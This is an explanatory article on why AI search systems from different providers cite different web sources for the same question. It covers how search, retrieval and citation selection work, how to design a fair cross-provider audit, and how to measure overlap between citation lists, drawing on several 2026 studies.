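# Why AI search systems from different providers cite different sources for the same question

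## How an AI search system finds and cites its sources

An AI search system searches the web and writes an answer with links to sources. Examples are OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini, Anthropic's Claude, Perplexity and Microsoft Copilot. The company that runs a system is its provider, and the sources that an answer shows the user are its citations. Two systems usually cite different pages for the same question.

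Sielinski (2026), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility*, printed two systems' answers to the question "top rated multivitamins for adults by experts". Perplexity cited four pages: a blog post by the vitamin maker Performance Lab, product round-ups from BBC Good Food and Men's Health, and a guide from the Center for Science in the Public Interest, an American consumer group. OpenAI's system, which Sielinski calls SearchGPT, cited only Yahoo's health site. The answers cited no websites in common and gave different advice. Perplexity named Performance Lab's multivitamin as the best overall, citing the company's own blog, while SearchGPT's answer began with a product from Thorne. These answers come from a single run of each system (one submission of the question), so part of the difference may be due to chance.

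Someone who asks only one system can't tell from the answer that another system might cite different sources. These systems have very large audiences. The analytics firm Sensor Tower estimated that ChatGPT's app had reached a billion monthly users by June 2026 (TechSpot, *ChatGPT becomes the fastest app to reach 1 billion monthly active users*, 2026), and SiliconANGLE reported that Gemini's app passed the same mark in August (*Google's Gemini AI app passes 1 billion monthly active users*, 2026).

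### From the question to the citations

OpenAI's help page *Searching the web with ChatGPT* gives the example of a biotech researcher who asks ChatGPT for the latest on cancer drugs that target CCR8, a protein found on certain immune cells.

In most current products, the model first chooses whether to search the web. It can answer many questions from what it learned in training, which researchers call its parametric knowledge. Anthropic's developer documentation, *Web search tool*, lists what prompts Claude to search: recent news, current prices, and facts about people or companies that may have changed. Claude responds to questions about established science, creative writing requests and greetings without searching. The CCR8 question asks for the latest information, so it should trigger a search. Developers can make searches more or less likely through the system prompt, the standing instructions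 a model receives before the user's question. OpenAI's *Web search*, a guide for programmers, also describes models that search before every response.

An AI search system usually cites nothing when it answers without searching. For *What Drives AI Citations?*, Chen and Koudas (2026) sent 651 questions about American home internet every day for 90 days to GPT-5.4 nano, a small OpenAI model, through its API, the interface that programs use instead of the app or website. They later sent the questions again and logged the model's searches. For questions where the model did not search this time, 83.1% of the earlier answers had carried no citation, compared with 7.1% for questions where it did.

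If the model does search, it usually converts the user's question into one or more queries of its own, a step known as query rewriting. For the CCR8 question, ChatGPT might search for "CCR8 immunotherapy drug development 2025" and, after seeing the results, "CHS-114 conference 2025". The researcher never mentioned CHS-114, an experimental drug, so the name must have come from the first results or the model's own knowledge. ChatGPT may also use the user's approximate location and, if memory is on, facts from earlier conversations. A request for nearby restaurants could then become a search for vegan restaurants in San Francisco. Two people who type the same question into the same product can therefore trigger different searches.

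The queries then go to a search engine, which can return only pages in its index, its stored collection of web pages, however good other pages may be. Gemini sends its queries to Google Search, and ChatGPT sends some of its queries to outside search companies. To be eligible for ChatGPT's results, a website must allow visits from OpenAI's crawler, the program that visits and reads web pages. The pages the search engine returns are the candidate pages, and a page gains exposure when it becomes available to the model in this way.

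The search returns candidate pages in ranked order, and often only part of their text reaches the model. The model reads from a context window, a limited span of text that holds the question, the instructions and the search results. OpenAI lets developers choose a low, medium or high amount of search material. Anthropic's newer Claude models can write and run a small program that filters the results before they enter the window. Higher-ranked pages are much more likely to be cited. In the home-internet replay, GPT-5.4 nano cited 43.8% of the pages at the top of its own search list, 12.2% of those in sixth to tenth place, and 3.5% of those in eleventh to twentieth.

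In the last step, the model writes the answer from both the search material and its parametric knowledge, and the system links particular parts of the text to particular pages. In an example from Google's developer documentation, Gemini is asked who won the Euro 2024 football tournament, searches for "UEFA Euro 2024 winner" and writes two sentences. One citation record covers characters 0 to 56 of the answer and points to Al Jazeera; another covers characters 57 to 124 and points to UEFA, European football's governing body. An app can turn these records into the small links that a reader sees.

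The steps do not always run once and in order, as the second CCR8 query suggests. In *Understanding ChatGPT Citations*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) captured the data that the ChatGPT website exchanges during a response. They studied four versions of the product between 29 March and 29 July 2026. GPT-5.4 Thinking, a version that reasons at length before it answers, used the search tool more than once in 71.3% of runs. The averages per run were as follows.

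| ChatGPT version | Questions tested | Queries | Main candidate pages | Cited pages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 32 | 2.36 | 39.38 | 5.91 |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 80 | 1.06 | 18.74 | 5.55 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 30 | 11.82 | 73.51 | 7.81 |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | 80 | 1.45 | 23.47 | 6.53 |

Only the GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.5 rows use the same questions, so the table is a poor guide to which version searches best. The last column may also count slightly too many pages, because it includes supporting pages that ChatGPT attaches to a chosen reference and may not display separately. Still, the table shows ChatGPT narrowing its candidates to a smaller set of cited pages. GPT-5.4 Thinking gathered about four times as many candidates as GPT-5.3 Instant but cited only two more pages.

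### Retrieved, cited and used pages

An AI search system can retrieve a page without citing it, and the page can influence the text of the answer whether or not it is cited. It helps to distinguish retrieval, citation and use because most comparisons between providers measure only citation.

AI search systems nearly always cite pages they have retrieved. In Chen and Koudas's replay of GPT-5.4 nano, all 22,315 citations they checked pointed to pages that the model's own searches had returned. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (Amani, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studied everyday use, through conversations that 613 people donated from their ChatGPT, Claude, Grok (from xAI) and DeepSeek accounts. Up to about 5% of the cited addresses, depending on the platform, did not appear in the search results, and the researchers attribute these to the model's memory. Most retrieved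 pages, however, are not cited. In those conversations, ChatGPT cited 13.3% of the pages it retrieved, Grok 1.8% and DeepSeek 34.1%.

Use is the hardest step to measure because nobody outside the provider can observe how the system forms a sentence. Amani and colleagues estimated it indirectly by splitting each answer into single factual claims and having a language model check whether the text of each page supported each claim. Human annotators agreed with the model's verdicts 93% of the time. For ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, between 14% and 53% of claims were supported by a page that the system retrieved but did not cite, and by no page that it cited. A further 15 to 20% or more had no support in any retrieved page. A match shows that a page contains the claim, but not that the model took the claim from that page, since it may have known the fact already. Some of the 14 to 53% therefore probably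 came from the model's memory rather than from uncited pages, but the method cannot measure how much.

The model's memory contributes to its answers. Chen and Koudas found that in 46% of cases where GPT-5.4 nano named a brand the question had not mentioned, such as an internet provider, no cited page named that brand.

Conversely, an answer can cite a page it hardly uses. *From Citation Selection to Citation Absorption* (2026) measures this separately as "absorption", or how far a cited page appears to influence the answer's wording and structure. *What Do Chinese-Language Generative Search Engines Cite and Surface?* (2026) classifies citations from a collection of 160,860 records as nominal, general or deep, depending on how much of the source's content the answer uses. Neither measure shows whether the page is accurate or supports the sentence next to the link.

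Two systems could therefore read many of the same pages and still display citation lists with no sources in common. They could also cite the same source when one used it heavily and the other barely used it.

### Exposure times selection

Tannenbaum (2026), in *Scoring With the Engine*, reduces the whole sequence to two factors. The probability that a system cites a page equals the probability that the page gains exposure, times the probability that the system cites it once exposed:

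P(cited) = P(exposed) × P(cited | exposed)

The vertical bar means "given that". Each probability is specific to a page, request, system and moment, so a change in any of these can change either factor. Exposure covers everything up to the point where the model receives the page: the decision to search, the queries, the index, the ranking and the trimming. Selection covers what happens after that. It depends partly on the page's relevance and reliability, but also on details such as its position in the context window and how the product formats citations.

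The full formula has another term, for pages that a system cites without having retrieved them. Tannenbaum's version leaves this term out, which treats it as zero. Zero matches the replay exactly for GPT-5.4 nano and is a close approximation for the consumer products, where at most about one citation in twenty came from outside the search results.

In a hypothetical example, system A's search retrieves a certain page in 50% of runs, and its model cites the page in 40% of those runs. The citation rate is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20, or about 20 in 100 runs. System B's model also cites the page 40% of the time when it is retrieved, but B's search retrieves it in only 5% of runs. Its citation rate is 0.05 × 0.4 = 0.02, or about 2 in 100 runs. The tenfold gap comes entirely from the search, though an observer might wrongly conclude that B's model is less likely to cite the page when it has it.

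A third system, C, might expose the page as often as A does but select it only 4% of those times. Its citation rate would be 0.5 × 0.04 = 0.02, the same as B's. Both systems would display the citation in about two of every hundred runs, although B rarely exposes the page and C exposes it half the time but rarely selects it. More runs would give a more precise estimate of the 0.02 but would not distinguish between these explanations, because displayed citations measure only the product of the two rates.

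Exposure has the same problem, because different search behavior can produce the same figure. B's 0.05 could come from a system that searches every time but finds the page in only 5% of runs, or from one that searches in only 10% of runs and finds the page in half of those (0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05). A publisher who wanted to be cited more often would face a different problem in each case.

Tannenbaum founded Aiso Boost, a company that sells software for measuring and improving visibility in AI search, and discloses this conflict of interest. The conflict does not affect the identity, which is ordinary probability, but it matters more for the audit in the same paper. The audit compared four systems on 15 commercial questions in June 2026 and found that most pairs of systems shared no cited page. Because the audit recorded only displayed citations, Tannenbaum does not claim to know which stage caused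 the systems to cite different pages.

A list of citations doesn't show whether a system never found a page or found it and left it out. One way to separate the two is to give several models the same set of pages, which fixes exposure at 1 so that only selection varies. This isolates the model's choice well, but it can't show which pages each system would have found for itself. The other way is to log the candidate pages alongside the citations, though providers differ in how much they disclose. OpenAI's API can return the complete list of addresses the model consulted, as well as the shorter list it cited. Gemini's API gave Chen and Koudas the queries and the sources used but no ranked list of candidates, and they could not replay Perplexity's searches at all.

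## Choosing the products, settings and questions to compare

An auditor has to choose which version of each product to test, which settings and questions to use, and what to count as a citation before collecting any answers. Any of these choices can create a difference between providers that users would never see, or hide one that they would see. In *Measuring AI Search Visibility for AEO and GEO*, Mehri, Mehrbod and colleagues (2026) use the term "capture path" for the combination of system, interface, location, device and extraction software used to make a measurement. (AEO and GEO are names for the business of getting pages cited by AI systems, and the four authors run a company that sells such measurements.) They point out that two citation figures can disagree because the studies measured different things, even if the systems behave alike.

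### App or API

Researchers often use an API because a program can send thousands of questions and get the citations back in a consistent format, but most people use the apps and websites. Three studies from 2026 compared OpenAI's API with ChatGPT, and all three found the API a poor substitute.

Jiang and colleagues tested whether an outsider could recover the citations on ChatGPT's website from other sources. They took 80 questions from Search Arena, a public collection of questions that people had asked AI search systems. Half were in Chinese and half in English, with equal numbers of factual lookups, syntheses, analyses and requests for recommendations. The researchers entered each question on the website 20 times with GPT-5.3 Instant and 20 times with GPT-5.5 Instant, in their own logged-in sessions. They also sent it 20 times to each corresponding model through OpenAI's API, with web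 search enabled, and collected up to five pages of ordinary Google results. They gathered all the responses and results for each question within the same three days.

They then pooled the pages that the website had cited in any run and checked how many appeared in the Google results or among the pages the API retrieved. Together, those two sources contained 28.3% of the URLs that GPT-5.3 Instant had cited and 26.2% of those from GPT-5.5 Instant. For hostnames, the part of a web address that identifies the site, the shares were 50.3% and 48.7%. These figures count every page the API retrieved, whether or not it cited the page. The pages it cited, which are all that many API studies record, included only 12.3% and 13.0% of the website's cited URLs.

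Chance accounts for some of this gap. More than 40% of the website's candidate pages appeared in only one of the 20 runs, so a second batch of runs on the same website would also have missed many pages from the first. Jiang and colleagues did not report a comparison between two batches of website runs, so how much of the gap comes from the API is unknown.

In *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured*, Encarnación, Behzad and colleagues (2026) found even less overlap. They put 401 multiple-choice questions to GPT-5.3 Instant through the API and through the logged-out ChatGPT website, three times each way, within one week. The questions came from two standard tests, BBQ for social bias and SafetyBench for safety. On each test, with search enabled, only 4% of the URLs and 7% of the domains cited for a question came from both the API and the website.

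These questions are unlike ordinary searches, though. One BBQ question describes a grandfather and grandson trying to book a cab and asks which of them was uncomfortable using the phone. No particular web page answers that, so the two routes were unlikely to lead to the same sources. The overlap for everyday questions may well be higher than 4%.

*Sources of Truth* (Nguyen, Noorily et al., 2026) compared the products and APIs of three providers. Between 25 June and 20 July 2026, seven annotators in the United States put 20 English questions about mental health to the free versions of ChatGPT, Perplexity and Google AI Overviews (the AI-written summaries on Google's results pages). They asked each question five times as written and five times with "List your Sources." added. They were told to stay logged out and start a new private session each time. They also asked three of the questions in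 six other languages. On 23 July, the team sent the same prompts through the providers' APIs to OpenAI's gpt-5.4-mini, Google's gemini-3.5-flash and Perplexity's Sonar.

Through the API, gpt-5.4-mini cited 31 different domains across all seven languages, while ChatGPT cited 641 in English alone. The figures below are for English only, so they can be compared directly.

| Provider | Domains cited by the product | Domains cited through the API |
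|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 641 | 21 |
| Google | 468 | 457 |
| Perplexity | 221 | 174 |

Testing the APIs instead of the products that people use reverses the ranking. An auditor who used only the APIs would report that OpenAI's system drew on the narrowest range of websites, although its consumer product drew on the widest.

Part of the reason is that gpt-5.4-mini searched the web in only 50.3% of requests. It may also be the wrong model to compare, since OpenAI doesn't disclose which model serves logged-out users. Annotators were told to ask again, up to five times, if an answer had no sources, while the team did not retry API requests. This probably lowered ChatGPT's share of answers without sources, which was 14.5% compared with 49.7% for gpt-5.4-mini, but it can hardly explain a thirtyfold difference in domains.

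An auditor also can't correct API results with a fixed adjustment, because the direction of the error varies. In the conversations that users donated to Amani and colleagues, Claude cited an average of 3.5 pages per answer. In the researchers' own API runs, Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 8.2. OpenAI's averages were nearly equal, at 4.0 in the donated conversations and 3.8 in the API runs, but Jiang's and Encarnación's results show that the cited pages can be very different even when the counts are similar.

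### Search settings, login, location and date

An auditor can reasonably either let each system choose whether to search or make it search every time. If search is optional, some systems will answer from memory more often than others, as they do for users. Forcing a search removes that difference, so the auditor can see more clearly which sources each system finds.

The wording of a prompt can change this setting by accident. In the mental health audit, gpt-5.4-mini searched 19.0% of the time on the plain English questions and 99.0% of the time when "List your Sources." was added. An auditor who adds such a request to make citations easier to collect will therefore measure a different behavior. The request mattered much less in the consumer products. Perplexity's average rose from 9.2 to 10.3 citations and Google AI Overviews' average fell from 13.4 to 12.3, although ChatGPT's rose from 27.3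 to 37.2.

Turning on web search doesn't guarantee a citation. Encarnación and colleagues selected web search in ChatGPT's menu, but more than half of its answers to the BBQ questions still cited no sources.

The auditor then has to decide how to score answers without sources. Suppose a system answers a question 100 times, gives sources in 50 of those answers, and cites a certain page in 20. The page's citation rate is 20% if all answers are counted, or 40% if only answers with sources are. Mehri and colleagues accept either figure as long as the study states which one it reports. Requests that fail for technical reasons need separate treatment, because scoring them as answers without sources will make pages seem to disappear from the citations and then return.

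Logging in gives access to paid models and lets the auditor see which model is in use, but it can also bring in memory and personal settings. Nguyen's and Encarnación's teams stayed logged out to avoid these effects. Jiang's team logged in, but ChatGPT switched to a fallback model without notice after 14 successful runs in one session and 16 in another. An auditor who missed the switch would have attributed two models' results to one. None of the three studies compared logged-in with logged-out sessions, so we can't tell from them how much logging in changes the citations.

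Location matters because a system can infer it from the user's internet connection. All of Nguyen's annotators were in the United States, which may have favored American sources even for questions in other languages. Some researchers instead name the country in the question. *Generative Engine Optimization* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared Canada and the United States with prompts that ended "in Canada" or "in USA". This tests the effect of naming a country rather than being in it, and a person in Toronto who asks for the best electric cars will often leave out "Canada".

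Collecting data weeks apart affects results more than most study designs allow for. In their 90-day collection, Chen and Koudas examined why some pages of a website attracted more citations than others. For GPT-5.4 nano, two-week periods spaced two weeks apart shared 40% of this variation, while those ten weeks apart shared only 14%. If an auditor questioned ChatGPT in June and Gemini in September, much of the difference between them could be due to the time between the two audits.

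### The questions and their wording

The number of citations in an answer varies with the question's subject and complexity. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) put 712 questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Perplexity and Gemini, and the answers averaged 10.9 citations on the environment, 8.4 on health and 7.7 on politics. In the mental health audit, answers about medication averaged 44.2 citations, while those about crisis resources averaged 9.7. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) collected Google AI Overviews for 3,481 medical questions and found that 10.6% of those for highly complex questions cited nothing, compared with 4.2% for simple ones.

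The choice of questions can change which system seems to cite more often. In a comparison that used the same model, week and settings throughout, the ChatGPT website gave at least one citation in 46.8% of answers on the BBQ test, and the API did so in 32.2%. On the SafetyBench test the order was reversed, with 60.6% for the website and 73.9% for the API.

It also matters who wrote the questions. Jiang used questions from real users. Chen and Koudas's main set was written for an American internet company, so it suits a study of that market but is of little use for estimating how often GPT-5.4 nano gives citations in general. The model cited at least one source in 69% of its answers to that set, but in only 35% of its answers to a second set about software for architects and builders.

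Chen, Chen and colleagues measured the effect of wording directly. They wrote seven variants of each of 100 English questions about consumer products, ten in each of ten categories such as laptops and electric cars. Four variants also asked for a justification, sources, direct quotations or confidence scores. The other three asked explicitly for a ranking, turned the question into a command, or cut it down to keywords. The researchers sent the questions through APIs to three models of the time: OpenAI's GPT-4o search preview, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Perplexity's Sonar Pro.

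The study compared the cited domains by Jaccard overlap, which is the number of domains two lists share divided by the number of distinct domains across both. Two lists of ten domains with five in common score 5/15, or about 0.33. Many of the overlaps between the original question and a variant were from 0.3 to 0.7, so a small change of wording could replace half of the cited domains. But the study did not compare these figures with repeats of the unchanged question, and some of the domains would probably have changed anyway.

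Changing the language had a larger effect, which varied by provider. The researchers translated the 100 questions into Chinese, Japanese, German, French and Spanish, and added Claude 3.5 Sonnet to the comparison. GPT-4o cited almost entirely different websites in each of these languages than in English, with overlap close to zero. Claude kept many of the same domains and still cited mostly English-language sites. Gemini and Perplexity were in between, with low overlaps. The highest in any category were about 0.32 for Gemini and 0.22 for Perplexity, both between English and German.

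All four models are now old, and newer ones may behave differently. But the result shows how language can create a difference between providers. Two systems might cite similar American review sites when asked a question in English but different sites when asked in Japanese, because only one of them switches to Japanese sites. A comparison that used only English questions would miss this difference.

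### What counts as a citation

Published citation figures for Perplexity can depend heavily on the counting rule. Chen and Koudas sent their internet questions to Sonar through the API between June and September 2026 and recorded no citation in 95.8% of its answers. Nguyen's annotators used Perplexity's website that same summer and found only one answer in 380 without a source.

Nguyen's team also tested Sonar through the API, and all 380 responses included sources. This is evidence against the obvious explanation, that the API leaves out sources the website shows. Sonar can't have skipped the search either, because it searches on every request.

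The most likely cause of the empty answers is that Chen and Koudas count a citation when the answer contains a link to a URL. According to Sielinski, Perplexity's API supplies its citations in a field separate from the answer's text. Mehri and colleagues found 1,150 sources in such fields across 77 Sonar responses, and a program that searches only the text for links would miss nearly all of them. Chen and Koudas don't explain the empty answers, so this is an inference, but it fits all of the results below.

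| Study | Route to Perplexity | What the researchers counted | Average per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and Koudas | Sonar, by API | URLs linked in the answer | 0.3 |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Free website | Links in the text, pop-outs and source lists | 9.7 |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Sonar, by API | Sources supplied with the answer | 12.9 |
| Mehri and colleagues | Sonar, by API | Sources in separate fields | 14.9 |

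Until someone settles the matter, the 95.8% is not good evidence that Perplexity cites less than its rivals. Citation counts for Perplexity also vary between studies. *From Citation Selection to Citation Absorption* reports an average of 16.35 citations, while *Answer Bubbles* (2026) reports 5.7, with none for about a quarter of the questions. *Answer Bubbles* paired Perplexity's search with a Grok model, so its "Perplexity" was a different system from the one on the website.

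The names of data fields can mislead too. Mehri and colleagues bought ChatGPT answers from a company that collects them automatically from the website. The data had one field called "search_results" and another called "sources", which looked like the candidate pages and the citations. Yet only 5 of the 604 cited URLs appeared among the 1,481 search results. The first field probably held the results of only one search among several, because the more direct logs from ChatGPT's API contradict the idea that it cites almost nothing it retrieves.

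On a website, the auditor has to decide which visible links to include. ChatGPT puts some links in its text and lists others in a side panel labelled "More", which has no counterpart in the API. Encarnación and colleagues left the panel out when they measured overlap, so that they compared equivalent sets of links. Nguyen's annotators copied every link they could find, including repeats. This suits a study of everything users see, but it gave ChatGPT an average of 32.3 citations per English answer, about three times Perplexity's 9.7. A few ChatGPT answers with very large numbers of links had raised its average, while the medians of all three products were between 10 and 12.

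Finally, the auditor needs a rule for when to count two addresses as the same. Some links carry a tag such as "utm_source" that records where a visitor came from, and unless the auditor removes it, one page will be counted as two. The auditor also needs a rule for subdomains. Nguyen's team counted www.nimh.nih.gov, the site of America's National Institute of Mental Health, as part of nih.gov. Jiang's team would have counted them separately, so its figure of about half the hostnames can't be compared with another study's figure for domains.

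### A protocol for a fair comparison

1. **Decide whose experience to measure.** For claims about what people see, use the website or app. Use the API for claims about software built on it, or run both on a sample of the questions to find out how far they differ.

2. **Choose the questions before seeing any answers.** Take them from real users if possible, cover several types, and report each type separately, because an overall average can hide a reversal like the one between BBQ and SafetyBench.

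3. **Fix the wording and the language.** Give every provider exactly the same text and don't ask for sources unless that request is under study. Add a few paraphrases, so that the result doesn't depend on one phrasing.

4. **Use a fresh session in one country, without memory.** Otherwise an earlier conversation or a different location could pass for a difference between providers. Record the model's name with every answer wherever the product reveals it, in case of a silent switch.

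5. **Leave search on its default setting first, then force it in a second batch.** The first batch shows what users get. Comparing the two shows how much of the difference comes from systems that chose not to search.

6. **Write the counting rule and test it by hand.** Open about 20 answers from each provider and compare the links on the screen, or the full API response, with what the software extracted. A check of this size would expose a rule that finds no sources in 96% of answers.

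7. **Question all the providers in the same few days, in mixed order.** A news event or an index update will then affect them all at about the same time. Ask every question at least twice, since a single answer can't separate the provider from chance.

8. **Save the complete responses and compare only questions that every system answered.** Gemini answered only part of Chen and Koudas's questions until 25 July, so they limited their comparisons between providers to the questions and days that all three had covered. With the full responses on file, the auditor can also correct a faulty counting rule later, when the products may have changed too much to repeat the test.

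## Measuring how far two lists of sources overlap

To compare two AI search systems, an auditor measures how similar their lists of cited sources are for each question. The choice of formula matters because the same two lists can score below 0.01 on one measure and above 0.5 on another.

Suppose ChatGPT cites 18 pages in answering a question, Perplexity cites 10 for the same question, and one page is on both lists. The list lengths are close to the averages in Tannenbaum's audit, which were 17.8 pages for ChatGPT and 10.0 for Perplexity.

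### Four ways to score the same lists

**Jaccard overlap** works for pages as well as domains. The two lists share one page out of 18 + 10 − 1 = 27 distinct pages, so the score is 1/27, or about 0.037. Identical lists score 1, and lists with nothing in common score 0. Encarnación and colleagues used the same kind of measure when they found that ChatGPT's website and API shared 4% of URLs, but they combined three runs from each before comparing.

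Jaccard overlap ignores the order of the pages and penalises lists of unequal length. Even if ChatGPT had cited all ten of Perplexity's pages, the score would be only 10/18, or 0.56, because ChatGPT cited eight more. Chen and Koudas found that, through the API, GPT-5.4 nano cited an average of 2.0 distinct pages per answer and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite cited 10.1. A list of two pages and a list of ten can't score above 0.2, even if the longer list includes both pages from the shorter one. Length alone is less of a problem when both lists are long. In Sielinski's repeated runs of single systems, the domain overlap barely changed as the lists grew.

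Empty lists need a separate rule. If only one system cites nothing, the score is 0, which looks like disagreement about sources even though the system may not have searched. If neither system cites anything, the formula gives 0/0, which is undefined.

**Containment** divides the number of shared pages by the length of the shorter list, which here gives 1/10. It removes the penalty for unequal lengths, since a short list that sits entirely inside a long one scores 1. But it ignores the other pages on the long list, so a system that cited 100 pages, including all ten of Perplexity's, would score 1 even though Perplexity cited none of the other 90. It is also crude for short lists. If the shorter one has two pages, the only possible scores are 0, 0.5 and 1.

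The two measures are most useful together. A low Jaccard score with high containment means that one system cites most of what the other cites and adds more. If both are low, the systems cite mostly different pages.

**Rank-weighted overlap** gives more credit for agreement near the top of the lists. In Tannenbaum's version, the first citation has a weight of 1, the second 1/2, the third 1/3 and so on, and a page that is missing from a list has a weight of 0. For every page on either list, the auditor takes the smaller of its two weights and the larger. The score is the sum of the smaller weights divided by the sum of the larger ones:

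J_w = Σ min(w_A, w_B) / Σ max(w_A, w_B)

The weights on a list of 18 sources add up to 3.495, and those on a list of 10 add up to 2.929. If the shared page comes first on both lists, the score is 1 / (3.495 + 2.929 − 1), or about 0.18. If it comes last on both, the score is about 0.009, roughly one-twentieth as high.

Rank-biased overlap, another measure of this kind, takes the share of pages that two lists have in common in their top one, top two, top three and so on, then averages these shares, giving less weight to each further depth. If the only shared page is first on both lists, the shares are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. In a common setting, each depth counts 0.9 times as much as the one before, so the first ten positions carry about 86% of the weight.

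All rank-based measures assume that a citation's position reflects its importance. That is reasonable for a page of search results, but in a written answer the first link may just support the first sentence, and products order their links differently. For this reason, Tannenbaum used the rank-weighted scores only as a check.

**Cosine similarity** compares how often two systems cite each website, usually across many questions. If a_i and b_i are the numbers of times the two systems cite domain i, then:

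cosine = Σ a_i b_i / (√Σ a_i² × √Σ b_i²)

The cosine similarity is 1 if both systems divide their citations among domains in the same proportions, and 0 if they have no domain in common. Suppose the page on both lists is a Reddit thread. ChatGPT cites Reddit four times in all and 14 other domains once each, while Perplexity cites Reddit three times and seven other domains once each. Reddit is the only one of the 22 domains that both systems cite. The cosine similarity is then (4 × 3) / (√30 × √16), or about 0.55, while the Jaccard overlap of domains is 1/22, or about 0.045.

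The gap arises because the formula multiplies and squares the counts, so a few frequently cited websites can determine the score. If every page in the example came from a different website, the cosine similarity would fall to 0.07.

Cosine similarity does not depend on the total number of citations, so a system could double all its counts without changing the score. When the counts are pooled across many questions, the score also does not depend on which question each citation was for. Suppose ChatGPT cites Reuters on a question about inflation and the Associated Press on one about an election, while Gemini does the reverse. The cosine similarity of their pooled counts is 1, the maximum, although they cited different sources on both questions.

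### How much overlap to expect by chance

Whether a score of 0.037 is low depends on what it is compared with. One option is Tannenbaum's matched-size baseline, which pools every page that any of the four audited systems cited for a question and calculates how much two lists would overlap if each system had drawn its citations from that pool at random.

For the ten questions that all four systems answered, the pool held an average of 43.4 pages. Lists of 18 and 10 pages drawn at random from a pool of 43 would share 18 × 10 / 43, or about 4.2 pages on average, for a Jaccard overlap of 4.2 / (28 − 4.2), or about 0.18. The example's single shared page is well below this baseline, since random lists would share one page or none only about 2% of the time.

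The real lists in the audit had an average Jaccard overlap of 0.0072 across all pairs of systems on those ten questions, compared with 0.1272 expected from random draws. Of the pairs, 86.7% had no page in common, compared with an expected 12.3%. ChatGPT and Google shared no page on any of the ten questions, although their expected overlap was 0.1793.

These results show that list length didn't cause the low overlap, since lists this long had room to share several pages. They don't support any further conclusion, because the pool contains only pages that at least one system cited. The web may hold hundreds of others that would have served equally well.

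If 900 pages were suitable, for example, random lists of 18 and 10 would share an average of 0.2 pages. Their Jaccard overlap would be about 0.007, almost exactly what Tannenbaum observed. Four systems drawing at random from those 900 pages would also produce a combined pool of about 43 pages and fall just as far below the baseline. The baseline therefore can't distinguish systems with different preferences from systems that pick almost at random from a large supply of similar pages. Repeated runs of one system are a better comparison for that, because they show how much overlap the same preferences produce.

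### What five studies found

Three other studies give context for Tannenbaum's results. *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* (Yang, 2025) analyzed the news websites cited in Search Arena conversations. *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (Grossman, Smith and colleagues, 2026) compared the sources of three Google products. *Navigating the Shift* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared four AI systems with ordinary Google results. A fifth figure comes from the counts published in *Synthetic Sources?*, which put limits on the overlap even though the study did not measure it.

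| Study | Questions and date | Systems or models | Unit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tannenbaum | 15 on AI visibility software, 6 June 2026 | ChatGPT, Copilot, Google, Perplexity | URLs, per question | Jaccard 0.0079 |
| Tannenbaum | As above | As above | Domains, per question | Jaccard 0.0265 |
| *Synthetic Sources?* | 712 on politics, health and the environment, published May 2026 | ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity | URLs, pooled | 1.3% to 3.8% cited by more than one provider |
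| Yang | About 24,000 user conversations, March to May 2025 | 12 models, including GPT-4o search preview, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Sonar Pro | News domains, pooled | Cosine below 0.33 for OpenAI with the others, about 0.53 for Google with Perplexity |
| Grossman and colleagues | 7,439 search queries, 7 and 8 December 2025 | Google Search, AI Overviews, Gemini 2.5 Flash | URLs, per query | Jaccard 0.11 to 0.18 |
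| Chen and colleagues | 1,000 requests for product rankings, published January 2026 | GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Sonar Pro, each against Google's top ten | Domains, per question | Jaccard 0.040 to 0.152 |

Tannenbaum's audit of four systems is the most direct comparison between providers. It compared 73 pairs of source lists, each pair from two systems that answered the same question on the same day. Of these pairs, 84.9% shared no page and 60.3% shared no domain. Google and Perplexity overlapped the most, at 0.0165 for pages and 0.0418 for domains. Containment averaged 0.021 on the ten questions that all four systems answered.

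The systems differed even in their leading sources. On those ten questions, no two systems shared a page among their first five citations, and the average rank-weighted overlap was 0.0027, lower than the unweighted 0.0072.

Tannenbaum also reports the average share of the four systems' combined list that each one covered: 42.6% for ChatGPT, 24.3% for Google, 23.6% for Perplexity and 11.4% for Copilot. Because the systems had so few pages in common, these shares mostly reflect how many pages each one cites, and ChatGPT's higher share doesn't show that it finds what the others find.

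The exact figures may not be typical. All 15 questions were about software for tracking visibility in AI search, which Tannenbaum's company sells. Because the company monitors several AI systems, it also benefits from a finding that watching one is not enough. The topic may lower the overlap, because many vendors and marketing sites publish similar comparison pages about such software. A question about tax deadlines, which has an obvious official source, might produce much more agreement. Tannenbaum has not released the full list of citations, so nobody outside the company can recheck the matching.

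**A limit from published totals.** *Synthetic Sources?* covers far more questions and has no such commercial interest. It reports that ChatGPT cited 10,453 sources, Copilot 6,007, Perplexity 5,636 and Gemini 5,168, and that the four together cited 26,266 distinct URLs. (Two of its tables disagree about which of the last two numbers belongs to Gemini, but this doesn't affect the total.)

The calculation works only if each provider's count leaves out repeats, and these counts do. The paper labels them as numbers of unique sources, and they add up to 27,264, well below the total number of citations. That total must be about 32,700, since Wikipedia's 1,189 citations made up 3.6% of it.

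The sum of 27,264 counts each page once for every provider that cited it, so it exceeds the number of distinct URLs by 998. A page cited by two providers adds one to this excess, a page cited by three adds two, and a page cited by all four adds three. The number of shared pages is therefore between 333, if nearly all of them were cited by all four providers, and 998, if each was cited by exactly two. That is between 1.3% and 3.8% of the distinct URLs.

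Tannenbaum's data can be used to check this reasoning, because the number of domains shared between systems is known. The four systems' separate domain counts add up to 407, but there were only 356 distinct domains. The excess of 51 implies that between 17 and 51 domains were cited by more than one system, and the actual number was 39.

The upper limit is 3.1% for health, 4.0% for the environment and 4.5% for politics. These limits count a page as shared even if ChatGPT cited it for one question and Copilot for another, so the share of pages that two providers cited for the same question cannot be higher.

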